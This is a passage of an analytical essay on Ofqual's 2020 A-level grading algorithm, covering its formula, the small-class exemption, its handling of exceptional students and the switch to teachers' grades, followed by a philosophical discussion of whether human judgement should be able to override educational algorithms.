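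In Ofqual's example, 6.7% of a school's past students had got an A*. The national figures predicted 5.2% for those students and 6.5% for the current students, and r was 0.89. The school's predicted share was 6.7 + 0.89 × (6.5 − 5.2), or 7.9%. With 35 students, this came to 2.75 places, so the first three in the ranking provisionally got an A*, the next five got an A, and so on. The boards then gave each student a mark based on her rank and set national grade boundaries on those marks to keep each subject's results close to the national prediction. Students nearest a boundary were the first to move up or down a grade.

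This formula does not use centre assessment grades. In a class large enough for the model to apply in full, a teacher's opinion affected a student's grade only through the ranking. The student's own GCSE results affected the grade only by slightly changing the prediction for the whole class.

Ofqual tested the model on 2019 results, leaving out schools with fewer than ten entries in a subject. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, the model's grade was within one grade of the real one for more than 90% of students. Ofqual considered the model's accuracy broadly comparable with that of ordinary marking, though it assumed in its tests that schools would rank their students correctly. Allowing a one-grade error also makes the test a poor check on how the model treats exceptional students, because a student who would have got an A* but is given an A counts as accurately graded.

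### A school with no A*s

Suppose a school enters 20 students for chemistry every year, and none of the last 60 got an A*. This year, one student has GCSE results that, based on national data, give her a 50% chance of an A*. Her teachers rank her first and submit an A* for her. For simplicity, suppose no other student at the school, past or present, had any chance of an A*.

Here c and p are both 0. Her 50% chance, spread over 20 students, makes q equal to 2.5%. If the exam boards can find everyone's GCSE results, r is 1, and the predicted share is

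P = 0 + 1 × (2.5% − 0) = 2.5%

This is half a place, and a school cannot receive half an A*. The boards' rounding rule provisionally gave a grade to the student in position ρ out of n if

(ρ − 0.5)/n ≤ P

For the first student out of 20, the left side is 0.5/20, which is also 2.5%, so she just gets the A*. On the scale the boards used for the final step, an A* provisionally started at 600 marks, and she would have exactly 600. Any rise in the national boundary would leave her with an A.

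Small changes unrelated to her performance in chemistry could also take away her provisional A*. If the boards could not find GCSE results for three of the 60 past students, r would be 0.95 and P would fall to 2.375%. She would then get an A unless the national boundary came down. The 50% chance is also generous. If it were 36.1%, as it was for the top group in Ofqual's illustration, P would be only 1.8%.

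A little bad luck among earlier students would do more damage. Suppose the school had taught one student like her in each of the past three years, and all three had just missed an A*. The chance of this is one in eight. The national prediction for past students, p, would then be 1.5/60, or 2.5%, the same as for this year's class. P would be 0, because the three near misses would have cancelled out her GCSE results.

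The rounding rule fits this situation poorly even when the prediction is right. If a hundred schools each had one student with a 50% chance of an A*, about 50 of them would have earned it. With the same value of P everywhere, the rule would provisionally give an A* to all of the students or to none. Their teachers might have known which ones were exceptional chemists, but the model did not use the grades those teachers had submitted.

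Ofqual aimed to give each student the grade she would most likely have achieved in the exam. If this student would have got an A*, an A is a measurement error. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal the error, because the exam boards would have applied the formula correctly.

### Small classes and private schools

Ofqual did let teachers' grades count in small classes, where a few past results are a weak basis for prediction. It measured the size of a class by combining this year's entries, n₁, with the total entries from the past years, n₂:

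N = 1 / (0.5/n₁ + 0.5/n₂)

If N was below 5, students received their centre assessment grades. If it was above 15, the model applied in full. Between these limits, the boards combined the two, giving the teachers' grades a weight of (15 − N)/10. For example, a class of 8 with 24 past entries has an N of 12, so the teachers' grades get a weight of 0.3. If the teachers put half the class at A or above and the model put 20% there, the combined figure is 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 20, or 29%. The chemistry class of 20 has an N of 30, so the model applies in full.

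The exemption made a large difference in some subjects. In German, 70% of schools had classes small enough for teachers' grades to stand, and the share of students at A or above was 15.8 percentage points higher than the national prediction. In maths, where only 9% of schools had such classes, the gap was 0.4 points. Ofqual had expected small classes to benefit. It considered lowering the grades of students in large classes to compensate, but decided that this would be unfair to them. The exemption therefore did not lower their grades, but it put them at a disadvantage in the competition for university places, since some of their rivals had kept their teachers' more generous grades.

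Critics objected that the exemption favoured private schools, which tend to have smaller classes. Ofqual's interim report gives the percentage of A-level grades at A or above by type of school:

| Type of school | 2019 | 2020 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 43.9 | 48.6 | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8 | 21.8 | +2.0 |
| Academy | 23.6 | 25.3 | +1.7 |
| Selective state | 36.0 | 37.2 | +1.2 |
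| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5 | 20.8 | +0.3 |

Increases differ between types of school in any year, as Ofqual commented, but the 4.7-point rise at private schools was larger than any change it reported for 2019, when changes ranged from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 0.8. The critics were right that private schools gained the most in points, but these schools had started from a much higher level. Their share of top grades grew by about 11%, compared with 10% at comprehensives. At grade C or above, comprehensives gained slightly more than private schools. The colleges, which often teach large classes, have the stronger complaint because their results barely rose on either measure.

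These figures do not separate small classes from large ones, so they do not show how much of the difference came from the exemption. The rule treated small classes the same in state and private schools, but it gave an advantage to schools that could afford small classes, and Ofqual knew that teachers' grades were generally higher than the model's.

The exemption routed some students to their teachers' judgement, but it selected them by class size. An exceptional student in a class of 20 needs that judgement at least as much as an ordinary student in a class of four.

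### The search for atypical students

Before it released the results, Ofqual looked for individual students the model might have misjudged. It was mainly concerned about very able students at schools with more average intakes, and it published its analysis that December in *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020*. It started by measuring how far each student stood out from the rest of her class:

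z = (x − μ)/σ

Here x is the student's score, μ is the class average, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. If a class has an average GCSE score of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8, a student with a score of 7.5 has a z of 2.5. Ofqual looked for students with a z above 2.

One search used GCSE results and another used teachers' centre assessment grades. In both, a student also had to rank in the top two of her class and have a centre assessment grade that differed from the model's calculated grade. Out of 738,418 A-level entries, the GCSE search flagged 2,485 and the other search flagged 2,272. Only 701 entries were on both lists.

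The two searches shared most of their conditions, yet less than a third of either list appears on the other. This makes it hard to treat either list as a reliable record of the students the model had failed. The searches may still have been useful, because each could have found students the other missed. For example, a student with ordinary GCSEs may turn out to be a brilliant physicist, and only her teachers' grades would show it.

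Both searches were bound to miss some students. The exam boards could not match 125,577 entries to GCSE results, so the GCSE search could not flag them. Neither search could flag a student whose grade from her teachers was too low by as much as her grade from the model, because the two grades agreed.

Standing out at GCSE was not a good sign of a problem with the calculated grade. Among entries with a GCSE z-score above 2, 64% had a calculated grade that matched the teachers' grade, compared with just under 60% of all entries. For entries that stood out on teachers' grades, the figure was 45%. Ofqual thought this might mean that searching by teachers' grades had worked better. However, an unusually high grade from a teacher is more likely to be above the model's grade whether or not the teacher is right, and Ofqual acknowledged that some of these grades might have been generous.

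Ofqual then looked at individual cases. In one class of 20, much like the chemistry example, the teachers had submitted one A*, no As, six Bs and 13 lower grades. The student with the A* was ranked first and had a z of 3.27 from her GCSE results, but the model gave her an A. For the other 19 students, the teachers' grades and the calculated grades add up to the same total if each grade counts as one step. The teachers had shown no sign of exaggerating, and Ofqual concluded that the model appeared to have put her at a disadvantage.

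In another class of 44 students, the teachers submitted five A*s and 15 As. The model gave no A*s and three As, and its grades averaged 1.2 grades below the teachers'. The student ranked first went from an A* to an A. Ofqual judged this appropriate because the teachers seemed to have been generous to the whole class.

The conclusion about the class is more convincing than the one about this student. Her GCSE results gave her a z-score of 3.58, so she stood out even more than the student in the smaller class. Teachers who overrate middling students may still be right about an exceptional one. Ofqual measured generosity by comparing teachers' grades with the model's predictions, so a school whose students had improved would also look generous. It recognised this problem at another school, where teachers had graded every biology student at A or above, although fewer than half had reached that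 level in the past. Ofqual said that statistics alone could not distinguish a real improvement of that size from an implausible claim.

### Why Ofqual relied on appeals

Cases like these led Ofqual to argue that no search of its data could reliably identify the students the model had graded unfairly. Suppose two hypothetical students, Amina and Beth, attend similar schools. Both have exceptional GCSE results, rank first in their class, and have a teacher's grade of A* and a calculated grade of A. If exams had gone ahead, Amina would have got an A* and Beth an A. Amina's calculated grade is too low, and Beth's teacher has overrated Beth, but their records are identical. Any rule that uses only those records and restores Amina's A* must also give one to Beth.

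Ofqual concluded that it should not try to correct such grades automatically. Its thresholds were largely arbitrary, and an automatic correction would have raised some grades that were already right and missed others that were wrong. Only an appeal, in which the school could supply new information about the student, could distinguish the right grades from the wrong ones.

The first part of this argument is sound, because a fixed rule cannot treat identical records differently. But a rule can be worth using even if it makes mistakes. Suppose 70 out of 100 students with records like Amina's and Beth's would have got an A*. Giving them all an A would be wrong for 70 students, while giving them all an A* would be wrong for 30. Ofqual accepted that a student like Amina is the more likely case when a school's other grades look accurate. The model relied on probabilities to lower students' grades,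 so it is hard to see why Ofqual needed near certainty to restore one.

Ofqual's strongest reply is that a correction must also be fair to students who narrowly miss the cutoff. A student with a z of 2.1 would get her A* back, while one with a z of 1.9 would not. This is a good reason not to change grades automatically, but a weaker reason not to review the cases. The two lists contained 4,056 entries, or about 0.5% of the total. Ofqual could have sent those cases back to the schools before results day and asked why each student was exceptional. Time was short, and students missing from the lists would still have needed an appeal. But even a list with many false alarms can help people decide which cases to check.

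An appeal would also have improved the decision only if it brought in evidence that the model lacked. A teacher who repeated that Amina deserved an A* would have added nothing, since Beth's teacher would say the same. A mock exam marked by an outside examiner would have been more useful, as would an explanation of why Amina differed from the school's earlier students, such as a recent move from a stronger school. Ofqual expected appeals to rest on "a solid evidence base", which seems optimistic. Good evidence would have made one answer more likely, but nobody could know what either student would have got in an exam that never took place.

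Appeals also had a practical weakness, since they could start only after students had received their grades, when universities were already deciding whom to admit. A student whose teachers, like the model, had underrated her had little reason to expect an appeal to help, because her school would have had to argue against its own grade.

Ofqual also had to decide which grade should replace a calculated grade when an appeal established that the model did not apply to a student. It chose the centre assessment grade, the grade her teachers had submitted, arguing that nothing from the model should influence the replacement. This was the obvious choice in most cases, because the two grades were usually only one apart. But Ofqual applied the same principle when the gap was wider. If a generous school had submitted an A* and the model had calculated a B, the student would receive the A*, even though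 an A might have seemed a sensible way to allow for the school's generosity.

This principle is simple and gives the student the benefit of the doubt, but the reasoning behind it is incomplete. The model's failure for one student does not make her teachers more accurate. If the school exaggerated her classmates' grades, that is still some evidence that it exaggerated hers too. The best defence of the principle is that nobody can reliably work out how much of the exaggeration applies to an exceptional student.

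Ofqual made an exception for students near the bottom of a ranking. In its example, a class had fewer weak students than in earlier years, and the model wrongly gave the two lowest-ranked students an E and a fail, although their teachers had submitted a C for each. Some students ranked above them had correctly received a D, so restoring the Cs would have put the two ahead of classmates whom the teachers considered stronger. Ofqual proposed giving each of the two students either the teachers' grade or the grade of the nearest student above for whom the model worked, whichever was lower. In this case, that was a D.

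### The higher of two grades

Nobody used this appeal route. When A-level students received their results on 13 August, 39% of the grades were lower than the ones their schools had submitted, and about 2% were higher. Most of the reductions were by a single grade. Predictions and results often differ by that much in a normal year, but Ofqual later accepted that students had found these differences unacceptable because they had had no chance to show what they could do. Before GCSE results came out on 20 August, Ofqual ordered the exam boards to give every student the higher of their centre assessment grade and their calculated grade. It also apologised for the distress the original results had caused.

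The change protected exceptional students without anyone having to identify them. The student in the class of 20 got her A*. So did the student in the class of 44 and the four classmates whose teachers had also submitted an A*. Students like Amina got the right grade, while students like Beth got one that was too high. Nobody's grade went down, so any remaining errors from teachers' generosity favoured the students.

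The drawback was a sharp rise in grades. Since no student received less than her centre assessment grade, at least 37.7% of A-level grades were now A or above, compared with 27.6% under the model and 25.2% the year before. *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* (Stratton, Zanin and Noden, 2021), a study for Ofqual, found that centre assessment grades were on average about half a grade higher than grades in earlier years, at both GCSE and A level. Students already at the top had little room to rise. An exceptional student regained the A* the model had denied her, but it set her apart less because nearly twice as many students now had one as in 2019.

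Teachers' grades could also have widened the gaps between groups. To test this, Stratton and colleagues compared the centre assessment grades with exam results from 2018 and 2019. For each year they estimated how grades varied with each feature, such as sex, deprivation or type of school, holding the others constant. Most of these relationships had barely changed. At A level the gap between boys and girls narrowed slightly in favour of girls, which may reflect a real trend or a small bias by teachers. Students at schools in the most deprived areas gained a little more than others, possibly because their grades had more room to rise.

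Private schools also gained slightly more than other schools, and small classes received slightly higher grades than large ones. These differences were already in the grades teachers submitted, before the exemption had any effect, so the exemption cannot fully explain the private schools' advantage. The student and school features in the analysis, excluding earlier exam results, together explained less than 1% of the variation in A-level grades.

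This is good evidence that teachers' grades did not cause large new inequalities between the groups studied. It does not show that the grades were fair, because the comparison was with exam results that may have contained unfair gaps. It also cannot show whether teachers graded any particular student correctly, since no student had an exam result to check the grade against.

Earlier exam results predicted the centre assessment grades slightly better than they had predicted real exam grades in previous years. Stratton and colleagues suggest that teachers may have ignored the luck that affects exams, such as nerves or favourable questions, and may also have relied too heavily on students' earlier results. If teachers did rely too heavily on those results, a student who had improved a great deal since her GCSEs could have received too low a grade from both her teachers and the model, and taking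 the higher of the two would not have helped her.

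## The case for giving people the final say

Ofqual expected schools to appeal for students like Amina because a teacher might know something about them that the exam boards' data left out. Some people apply the same reasoning to every educational algorithm and conclude that a teacher or official should always be able to overrule it. They argue that any general rule will go wrong for some students, and that only someone who looks at the individual student can tell when it has. Aristotle made this argument about laws in the fourth century BC.

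### Correcting a rule as its author would have done

In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that laws have to be general, but that on some matters no general statement is right in every case. Lawmakers then choose a rule that is usually right, knowing that it will sometimes be wrong. Aristotle blames neither them nor the law, because he thinks human affairs are too varied for any rule to fit perfectly. When a rule does not fit a case, equity means deciding the case as the lawmaker would have if he had been there. Aristotle compares this to the flexible lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to the shape of a stone.

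Equity in this sense requires the person correcting a rule to work out what its author was trying to achieve and decide accordingly, rather than do whatever seems kind. It can therefore correct a measurement error, but it helps less when the standard itself is unfair. If a university rewards AP grades because it wants students from schools that teach AP classes, the author of that rule would still turn down an applicant whose school has none. Anyone who thinks this unjust has to argue for a different rule.

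It can also be hard to say who the lawmaker is. Nobody decided how much weight a dropout model should give to a particular combination of absences and low marks, because a program calculated the weights from past records. But people did decide what the model should predict and what schools would do with the predictions, and a teacher can ask what they intended.

### A student whose circumstances no field records

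Suppose a school admits students to advanced maths if they average at least 65 over six tests. Nadia scored 82, 84, 41, 38, 45 and 80, an average of just under 62, so the school's program puts her in the ordinary class. Her father had a stroke after the second test, and for two months she spent most evenings at the hospital interpreting for him. The school's records have fields for marks, attendance and disabilities, but no field for a family illness.

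The argument for letting her teacher overrule the program has five premises:

1. An educational algorithm applies a general rule to a fixed set of facts about each student.
2. For some students the result will defeat the rule's own purpose, because a relevant fact is missing or matters in a way nobody foresaw.
3. Nobody can write all these exceptions into the rule in advance.
4. An experienced person who knows the student can often recognise such a case, and a program cannot.
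5. A school should give each student the result that the rule's purpose supports, if it can find out what that is.

A person who knows the student should therefore be allowed to override the algorithm, provided that such people correct more results than they make worse, which only evidence can establish.

The maths rule is meant to admit students who can cope with the course. Owen has the same six marks as Nadia, but nothing unusual happened to him. The three tests he did badly in were on algebra, which he still cannot do. The teacher knows about the hospital and has since watched Nadia solve algebra problems without help, so she would admit Nadia and not Owen. No rule that used only the six marks could do this, just as no rule could separate Amina from Beth.

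To justify an override, the teacher needs to know how the father's illness affected Nadia's marks and what she can do now. The illness alone would not be enough, because if Nadia had missed the algebra lessons and never caught up, she would be no readier for the course than Owen.

The school could add a field for family illness. This would help it find some students like Nadia, but the field would look the same for those who had caught up and those who had not. The next student might have a different problem, such as a flooded home or a medicine that made her drowsy during tests. Adding fields is often worthwhile, but premise 3 remains true because the fields will never cover every problem a student might have.

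The premises also apply to students who benefit from the rule. Suppose Felix averages 67, but his teacher knows that he had already practised three of the tests with a private tutor. She has the same kind of reason to keep him out as she had to let Nadia in. Many people would object to that override because Felix met the published requirement. Aristotle's description favours leniency, since his equitable person takes less than the law allows him. But anyone who wants overrides only in students' favour needs an extra premise, for example that a student may rely on a rule she has satisfied.

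### Practical wisdom

Premise 4 depends on a skill that Aristotle calls *phronesis*, translated as practical wisdom or prudence. In *Book 6* of the *Ethics*, he argues that it requires knowledge of particular things as well as general truths. Someone who knows that white meat is healthy, but not which meats are white, will help a patient less than someone who knows only that chicken is healthy.

In Book 6 of *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle thinks a young person can be a good mathematician but not practically wise, because practical wisdom requires knowledge of particulars, which comes from experience. He also compares practical wisdom to perception. An experienced person sees what a situation requires much as we see that a figure is a triangle, without deducing it. Aristotle concludes that we should respect the opinions of experienced people even when they cannot prove them.

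There are two reasons to think nobody could write this skill down as a set of rules. The circumstances that might matter are endless, and applying a rule itself takes judgement. For example, a school might tell its teachers to override a placement if a serious event at home explains the low marks. Teachers would still have to judge whether an event was serious and whether it explained the marks. If the school defined both terms, teachers would have to judge whether a case met the definitions.

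These reasons show that written rules cannot fully replace judgement, but they do not show that only people can have it. Machine-learning models also learn from examples, without anyone writing the rules down. In that respect they are more like Aristotle's man who knows about chicken than the one who knows the theory.

Respecting unproved opinions also makes bias harder to detect. If the teacher can say only that she has an eye for who is ready, Owen cannot check whether she has judged his algebra or merely dislikes him.

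### Judgement about the purpose of teaching

The educational theorist Gert Biesta (2015), in *How does a competent teacher become a good teacher?*, gives a reason for relying on teachers that would apply even if a program had every relevant fact. He argues that education has three kinds of purpose: giving students knowledge and skills, introducing them to traditions and ways of behaving, and influencing what sort of people they become, for instance how independent or compassionate they are. Success in one area can undermine another. Constant pressure to perform may improve test results, but it can also damage students as people and teach them to compete rather than cooperate. Research can help a teacher predict these effects, but it cannot settle which purpose should come first for a particular student, because that is a question about values.

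Suppose a tutoring program correctly estimates that a pupil has a 70% chance of knowing how to add fractions, and sets her ten more questions. Her teacher sees that the pupil is close to giving up on maths and lets her work on a puzzle with a friend instead. A more accurate student model would not settle this disagreement, because the teacher accepts the estimate but disagrees about what the pupil needs most.

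Biesta adds that students learn from how teachers treat them as well as from what they are taught, so an effective method may still be a bad one. For example, a program that raises scores by rewarding quick answers may also teach pupils to be ashamed of thinking slowly. In *The future of teacher education*, Biesta follows Aristotle in describing educational judgement as a quality of the person, and denies that scientific evidence could replace it.

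This argument is more convincing for teaching than for grading. Universities and employers rely on an exam grade to give them the same kind of information about every student. A teacher who raises a grade to protect a student's confidence may serve one of Biesta's purposes, but she misleads everyone who relies on the grade. His argument supports giving teachers the final say over exercises, extra help and perhaps placement, but it does little to support letting them change exam results.

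### Decisions that computers should not make

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who created the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, argued that people should keep some decisions even if they are no better than computers at making them. In a passage quoted in *Judging Computation*, he accepted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may even reach "correct" ones, but said that "they ought not be given such tasks." According to Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025), he was willing to consider a sufficiently advanced computer "a kind of animal", but he still thought that only humans should attempt certain acts of thought.

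In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum distinguished deciding from choosing, according to SSRC's summary of the same title. Deciding is calculation, which can eventually be programmed. Choosing requires judgement, which can take account of non-mathematical things such as emotions. *The Limits of Computation* quotes his wider concern that computers had strengthened people's existing tendency to think of themselves as mechanisms. This might happen in a school if teachers began to treat an estimate of 0.69 as a fact about a pupil's mind.

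Weizenbaum concedes that computers may get the answer right, so nobody can refute him by building a better program. But he then needs to explain what is wrong with a correct decision made by a computer. The SSRC's summary gives the reason that computers will always lack compassion and wisdom. That would explain why their decisions might often be bad, but not why a school should reject a good one. A better reason might be that a school owes its students a decision-maker who can answer to them.

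His examples also leave the scope of the claim unclear. Judges and psychiatrists make decisions about a person's freedom and state of mind. Choosing a student's next fractions exercise has little in common with those decisions, but deciding whether to expel her, or whether to accept her reason for missing an exam, is much closer to what he had in mind.

### Individual justice

In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Reuben Binns (2022) argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice, the demand that each case be judged on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. On this view, an algorithm cannot give a student individual justice.

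He distinguishes individual justice from consistency and from non-discrimination. The maths rule is consistent because students with the same marks get the same placement. It may also be non-discriminatory, if it puts no group at an unfair disadvantage. Nadia could accept both points and still complain that nobody had considered her case.

An earlier paper helps to explain why Binns thinks a program cannot meet this complaint. Computer scientists have tried to design models that are fair to individuals as well as to groups, and they usually take this to mean that similar people should get similar results. One way to write the condition is

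|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

Here f(x) and f(y) are the scores the model gives to two students, and d(x, y) is how much the students differ in the respects that matter for the decision. The designers have to choose how to measure that difference. If they use only the six marks, the difference between Nadia and Owen is 0. The condition that computer scientists call individual fairness then requires the model to give them the same score, which is unjust by the standard of individual justice.

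A better measure of difference would help some students. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, imagines a college that believes hardship lowers one group's scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, by an average of 100 points. The college could treat a 1500 from that group as similar to a 1600 from another. This may well be fairer than using the raw scores, but it gives the same 100 points to everyone in the group, including a student with rich parents and a private tutor, and nothing to a student outside the group who has had a much harder time.

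Binns concludes that such a model still treats each student as one of the people who share her recorded features. To judge her case on its own merits, the college would have to be open to new kinds of information and to reasoning that applies only to her. A procedure that accepts only a fixed range of inputs would not allow this.

Individual justice can conflict with treating like cases alike. Suppose Priya has almost the same marks and circumstances as Nadia but a different maths teacher. Both teachers consider their student's case carefully and on its merits, but Nadia gets into the advanced class and Priya does not. Priya will naturally point to Nadia's placement. On a strict reading of individual justice, her teacher should ignore the comparison, but that would leave Priya with a serious complaint of her own.

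The conflict is smaller than it first appears. Nadia and Owen were alike only on paper, so treating them differently is consistent once we know what happened to them. But if the school promises to treat Priya as it treated Nadia, it turns Nadia's case into a small general rule, and Priya's teacher is then generalising from it. A school that wants consistent overrides has to accept some generalising.

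Binns (2022) also warns that institutions may apply human judgement unevenly, giving individual justice to some people but not others. If teachers look closely only at students whose parents complain, individual justice becomes another advantage of having confident parents. England's 2020 exemption for small classes was similarly uneven.

### Treating students as individuals

Philosophers have a related debate about what it means to treat someone as an individual. Lauritz Munch and Nicolai Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, discuss a college admissions officer, Parker, who rejects an applicant, Muhammad, after glancing at his CV. Parker infers from the name that Muhammad belongs to a racial group with a higher crime rate, and does not want to risk admitting a criminal. Nearly everyone agrees that Parker wrongs Muhammad, but they disagree about why, and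 the reason determines what algorithms may do.

*Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (2018) observes that the complaint is hard to define and sets out four possible meanings. One is that the decision-maker relied on a false generalisation. If that were the whole problem, an accurate model would treat everyone as an individual, and Nadia would have no complaint against a rule that was right about most students with her marks.

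Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's definition, which Munch and Knudsen quote, is more demanding. You treat someone as an individual if and only if you take account of all the relevant information reasonably available to you, whether or not it is statistical. Under this definition, a school can use group statistics and predictions but cannot rely on them alone when it could easily learn more. Nadia's school fails the test because her teacher already knew about the hospital, though a school that had no reasonable way of finding out would pass. A teacher who ignores a well-tested prediction because she prefers her own impression also fails to treat the student as an individual.

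In *Treating People as Individuals*, Benjamin Eidelson (2013) bases his account on autonomy, a person's capacity to make her own choices. He does not object to generalising from past cases, but he requires us to respect people's individuality, which he describes in a later article as a central part of their moral standing. On this view, Parker is wrong to treat other people's behaviour as decisive evidence of what Muhammad will choose to do. A school may therefore use a dropout prediction to decide whom to offer help, but it may not treat the prediction as conclusive, for example by giving up on a student because others with her record left.

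Munch and Knudsen criticise both accounts. They agree with Eidelson that Lippert-Rasmussen's definition makes the wrong look like ordinary carelessness with evidence. But they object to Eidelson's account because someone who wrongly locks you up disregards your autonomy but not necessarily your individuality. They propose that we take proper notice of people as agents, who act on their own beliefs, desires and intentions. Since people sometimes act together, this can also mean recognising them as members of a group. A tutoring program fails to do this if it credits one pupil with answers she worked out with her friends.

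A legal argument shows what students lose when their results depend on other people's. In *The Death of the Legal Subject*, Katrina Geddes (2022) asks us to imagine buying a ticket for a concert that 99% of the audience attends without paying. If a court held you liable because you had probably not paid either, your decision to buy a ticket would have made no difference. The student ranked first in her chemistry class could likewise say that what she did made no difference to her calculated grade of A.

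Geddes also compares two kinds of evidence about a car that injured a pedestrian. In one case, a witness who is right 80% of the time identifies the car as an Uber. In the other, 80% of the ride-sharing cars in the area are Ubers. The probability is the same, but courts are more willing to rely on the witness. Geddes suggests a practical reason for this. If Uber always paid, rival companies would have less incentive to drive safely. Similarly, students would have less reason to work if their school's past results determined their grades.

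These arguments imply that a school must look for evidence about the student herself and let her choices affect the result. An ordinary exam does both, even if a computer marks it, so none of the arguments shows that a person must have the final say.

### Teachers also generalise

One objection to individual justice is that people cannot judge a case without generalising either. Nadia's teacher thinks the hospital visits explain the low marks because she has seen worry and lack of sleep affect other students. She thinks Nadia is ready for the course because students who solve problems unaided have usually coped with it. Without what she had learned from earlier students, she would not know how to interpret Nadia's story. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer has defended generalisation for reasons like these, but some of the generalisations teachers make are prejudices.

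This objection defeats individual justice in the strict form that Binns defines. It also reveals a difference between Binns and Aristotle, whose practically wise person relies on long experience of earlier cases. But a weaker version of individual justice survives. The teacher can notice an unexpected fact, decide which earlier students are relevant, and ask Nadia a question to check whether the comparison holds. The maths program can do none of this, because its designers decided in advance what would count. Nadia can reasonably ask for a decision-maker who will consider any fact that bears on her case, though that person may still use what they know about other students.

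### Programs that can read a student's letter

The maths program is easy to criticise because it averages six numbers. A school could instead give a language model Nadia's marks, a description of the course, and a letter from her explaining what happened. The model could take account of circumstances its designers had never considered, generate a follow-up question for her, and give reasons for its recommendation. Premise 1 would then be false, because the procedure would not depend on a fixed set of facts. Premise 3 would still be true but would matter less, because nobody would have to list the exceptions in advance. The argument would depend on premise 4, particularly the claim that a program cannot recognise a case the rule does not fit.

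Whether such a model could have practical wisdom depends partly on what Aristotle's term requires, and *Book 6* offers some support to both sides. He does not require a practically wise being to be human, since he reports that people credit even some animals with practical wisdom if they show foresight about their own lives. Language models have also learned from far more descriptions of human experience than any teacher could collect. But Aristotle requires more than good answers, because a practically wise person aims at what is good for human beings and acts to bring it about. He also warns that fluent speech is poor evidence of understanding. He says young people can use the language of philosophy correctly without any conviction about what it means, and a sceptic could say the same of language models.

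But a model without practical wisdom in this full sense might still be useful to Nadia. Premise 4 is about recognising exceptions, and if the model did that as reliably as her teacher, Nadia would end up in the right class whether or not it cared about her. Its lack of care matters more to Weizenbaum, who thought some decisions should be made by a being with compassion even when a computer would reach the same answer.

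Schools would have to test how reliably a model recognises exceptions. In the study by Tan and colleagues, simply labelling a writer as an English learner changed the models' feedback. Nadia's letter would contain a similar cue, since it would mention that she interprets for her father. A model might respond to the kind of student she appears to be and overlook what she has written.

Nadia's teacher also knows things the letter may leave out. She watched Nadia solve the algebra problems, she could probably tell if the letter exaggerated, and she may know of another student who would be too embarrassed to write one. The teacher could write all this down for the model, but its recommendation would then depend heavily on her judgement. An official who had never met Nadia, and had only her letter and five minutes to read it, might do worse than the model.

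Premises 2 and 5 still hold after both objections, because some results will still defeat a rule's purpose and a school should still correct them if it can. Premise 4 holds only in part. A person who knows a student can often recognise an exception, but the assumption that a program never could no longer seems safe. The case for giving people the final say now depends on what a particular person knows about a particular student, unless Weizenbaum is right that some decisions belong to people regardless.

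### What a school would have to provide

To meet this standard, the person who signs off the algorithm's results needs the authority to depart from the formula, not just to check that the program applied it correctly. The IB's second examiners had no such authority over the school factor in 2020. Teachers who have this authority must also be free to use it. If a head teacher treats every override as a mistake to explain, they will soon stop making them.

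Reviewing placements also takes time. A school with 240 students in a year group would need 80 hours to spend 20 minutes on each placement, and that covers only one decision in one subject. Reviewing placements only for students who ask would save time but create the uneven treatment that Binns warns about. Biesta acknowledges that schools now often leave teachers little scope to use their judgement, and an algorithm bought to save staff time is unlikely to give them more.

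Knowledge of the student is the hardest of these to supply. A class teacher may have it by the end of the first term, though knowing the student well can also make her too generous or too harsh. A distance-learning university with thousands of students may have nobody who knows a particular student well. It could employ tutors to stay with the same students for several years, but that would be expensive. Otherwise, the final say would go to someone who has only the student's file and may know no more about the student than the program does.

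## The case for consistent rules over case-by-case judgement

An official who has only a student's file works from the same facts as the algorithm. Supporters of consistent rules argue that a formula will usually combine those facts more accurately than the official, and will treat students with the same record alike. Some argue that even a teacher who knows the student should often follow a rule that seems to fit that student badly.

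### Why follow a rule that fits badly?

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes a rule as a generalisation that people follow even where it defeats its own purpose. For example, a minimum driving age of 16 is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but it bans some responsible 15-year-olds (over-inclusion) and lets some reckless 17-year-olds drive (under-inclusion).

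The rule that students need an average of 65 for advanced maths has similar faults, since it leaves out Nadia, who could cope with the course, and lets in Felix, who had practised some of the tests.

A teacher could treat the cutoff of 65 as a rule of thumb and ignore it whenever it leads to the wrong decision, which Schauer calls particularistic decision-making. She could also decide case by case but weigh the benefits of having a rule, such as students knowing in advance what score they need. He calls this rule-sensitive particularism. Or she could treat the rule itself as a reason to keep Nadia out, even though she believes Nadia would cope. Schauer counts only this last approach as rule-based.

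These rules need not be absolute. Schauer thinks American law mostly treats a rule as a strong presumption, which officials follow unless they have "a reason of great strength" not to. They cannot give the rule less weight because its benefits seem small in the case before them. Under such a presumption, Nadia's teacher might still be able to admit her, since the teacher has strong evidence that Nadia would cope, but a teacher who merely felt that a student with an average of 64 deserved a chance could not make an exception.

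The argument for limiting teachers in this way is mainly about power. Schauer observes that officials who reconsider their role in each case will usually conclude that they should have more power. He also objects to designing rules for ideal decision-makers, when real institutions have to rely on the people they employ. "Generalization disempowers individual discretion when discretion is not to be trusted," he told the Harvard Gazette (*Schauer*, 2003). A school that lets Nadia's teacher override the program will probably have to let her colleagues do the same, including any who have favourites.

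A presumption raises a practical problem, because the teacher cannot know whether there is a strong reason to depart from the rule unless she looks for one. Schauer tentatively suggests that the official take a quick look and follow the rule unless there is an obvious reason not to. This would save a school most of the time that full reviews take, but it would favour students whose difficulties are easy to see. Nadia's teacher happened to know about the hospital, but if a student kept her family's troubles to herself, the rule would still be applied to her.

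### Generalisations that people can check

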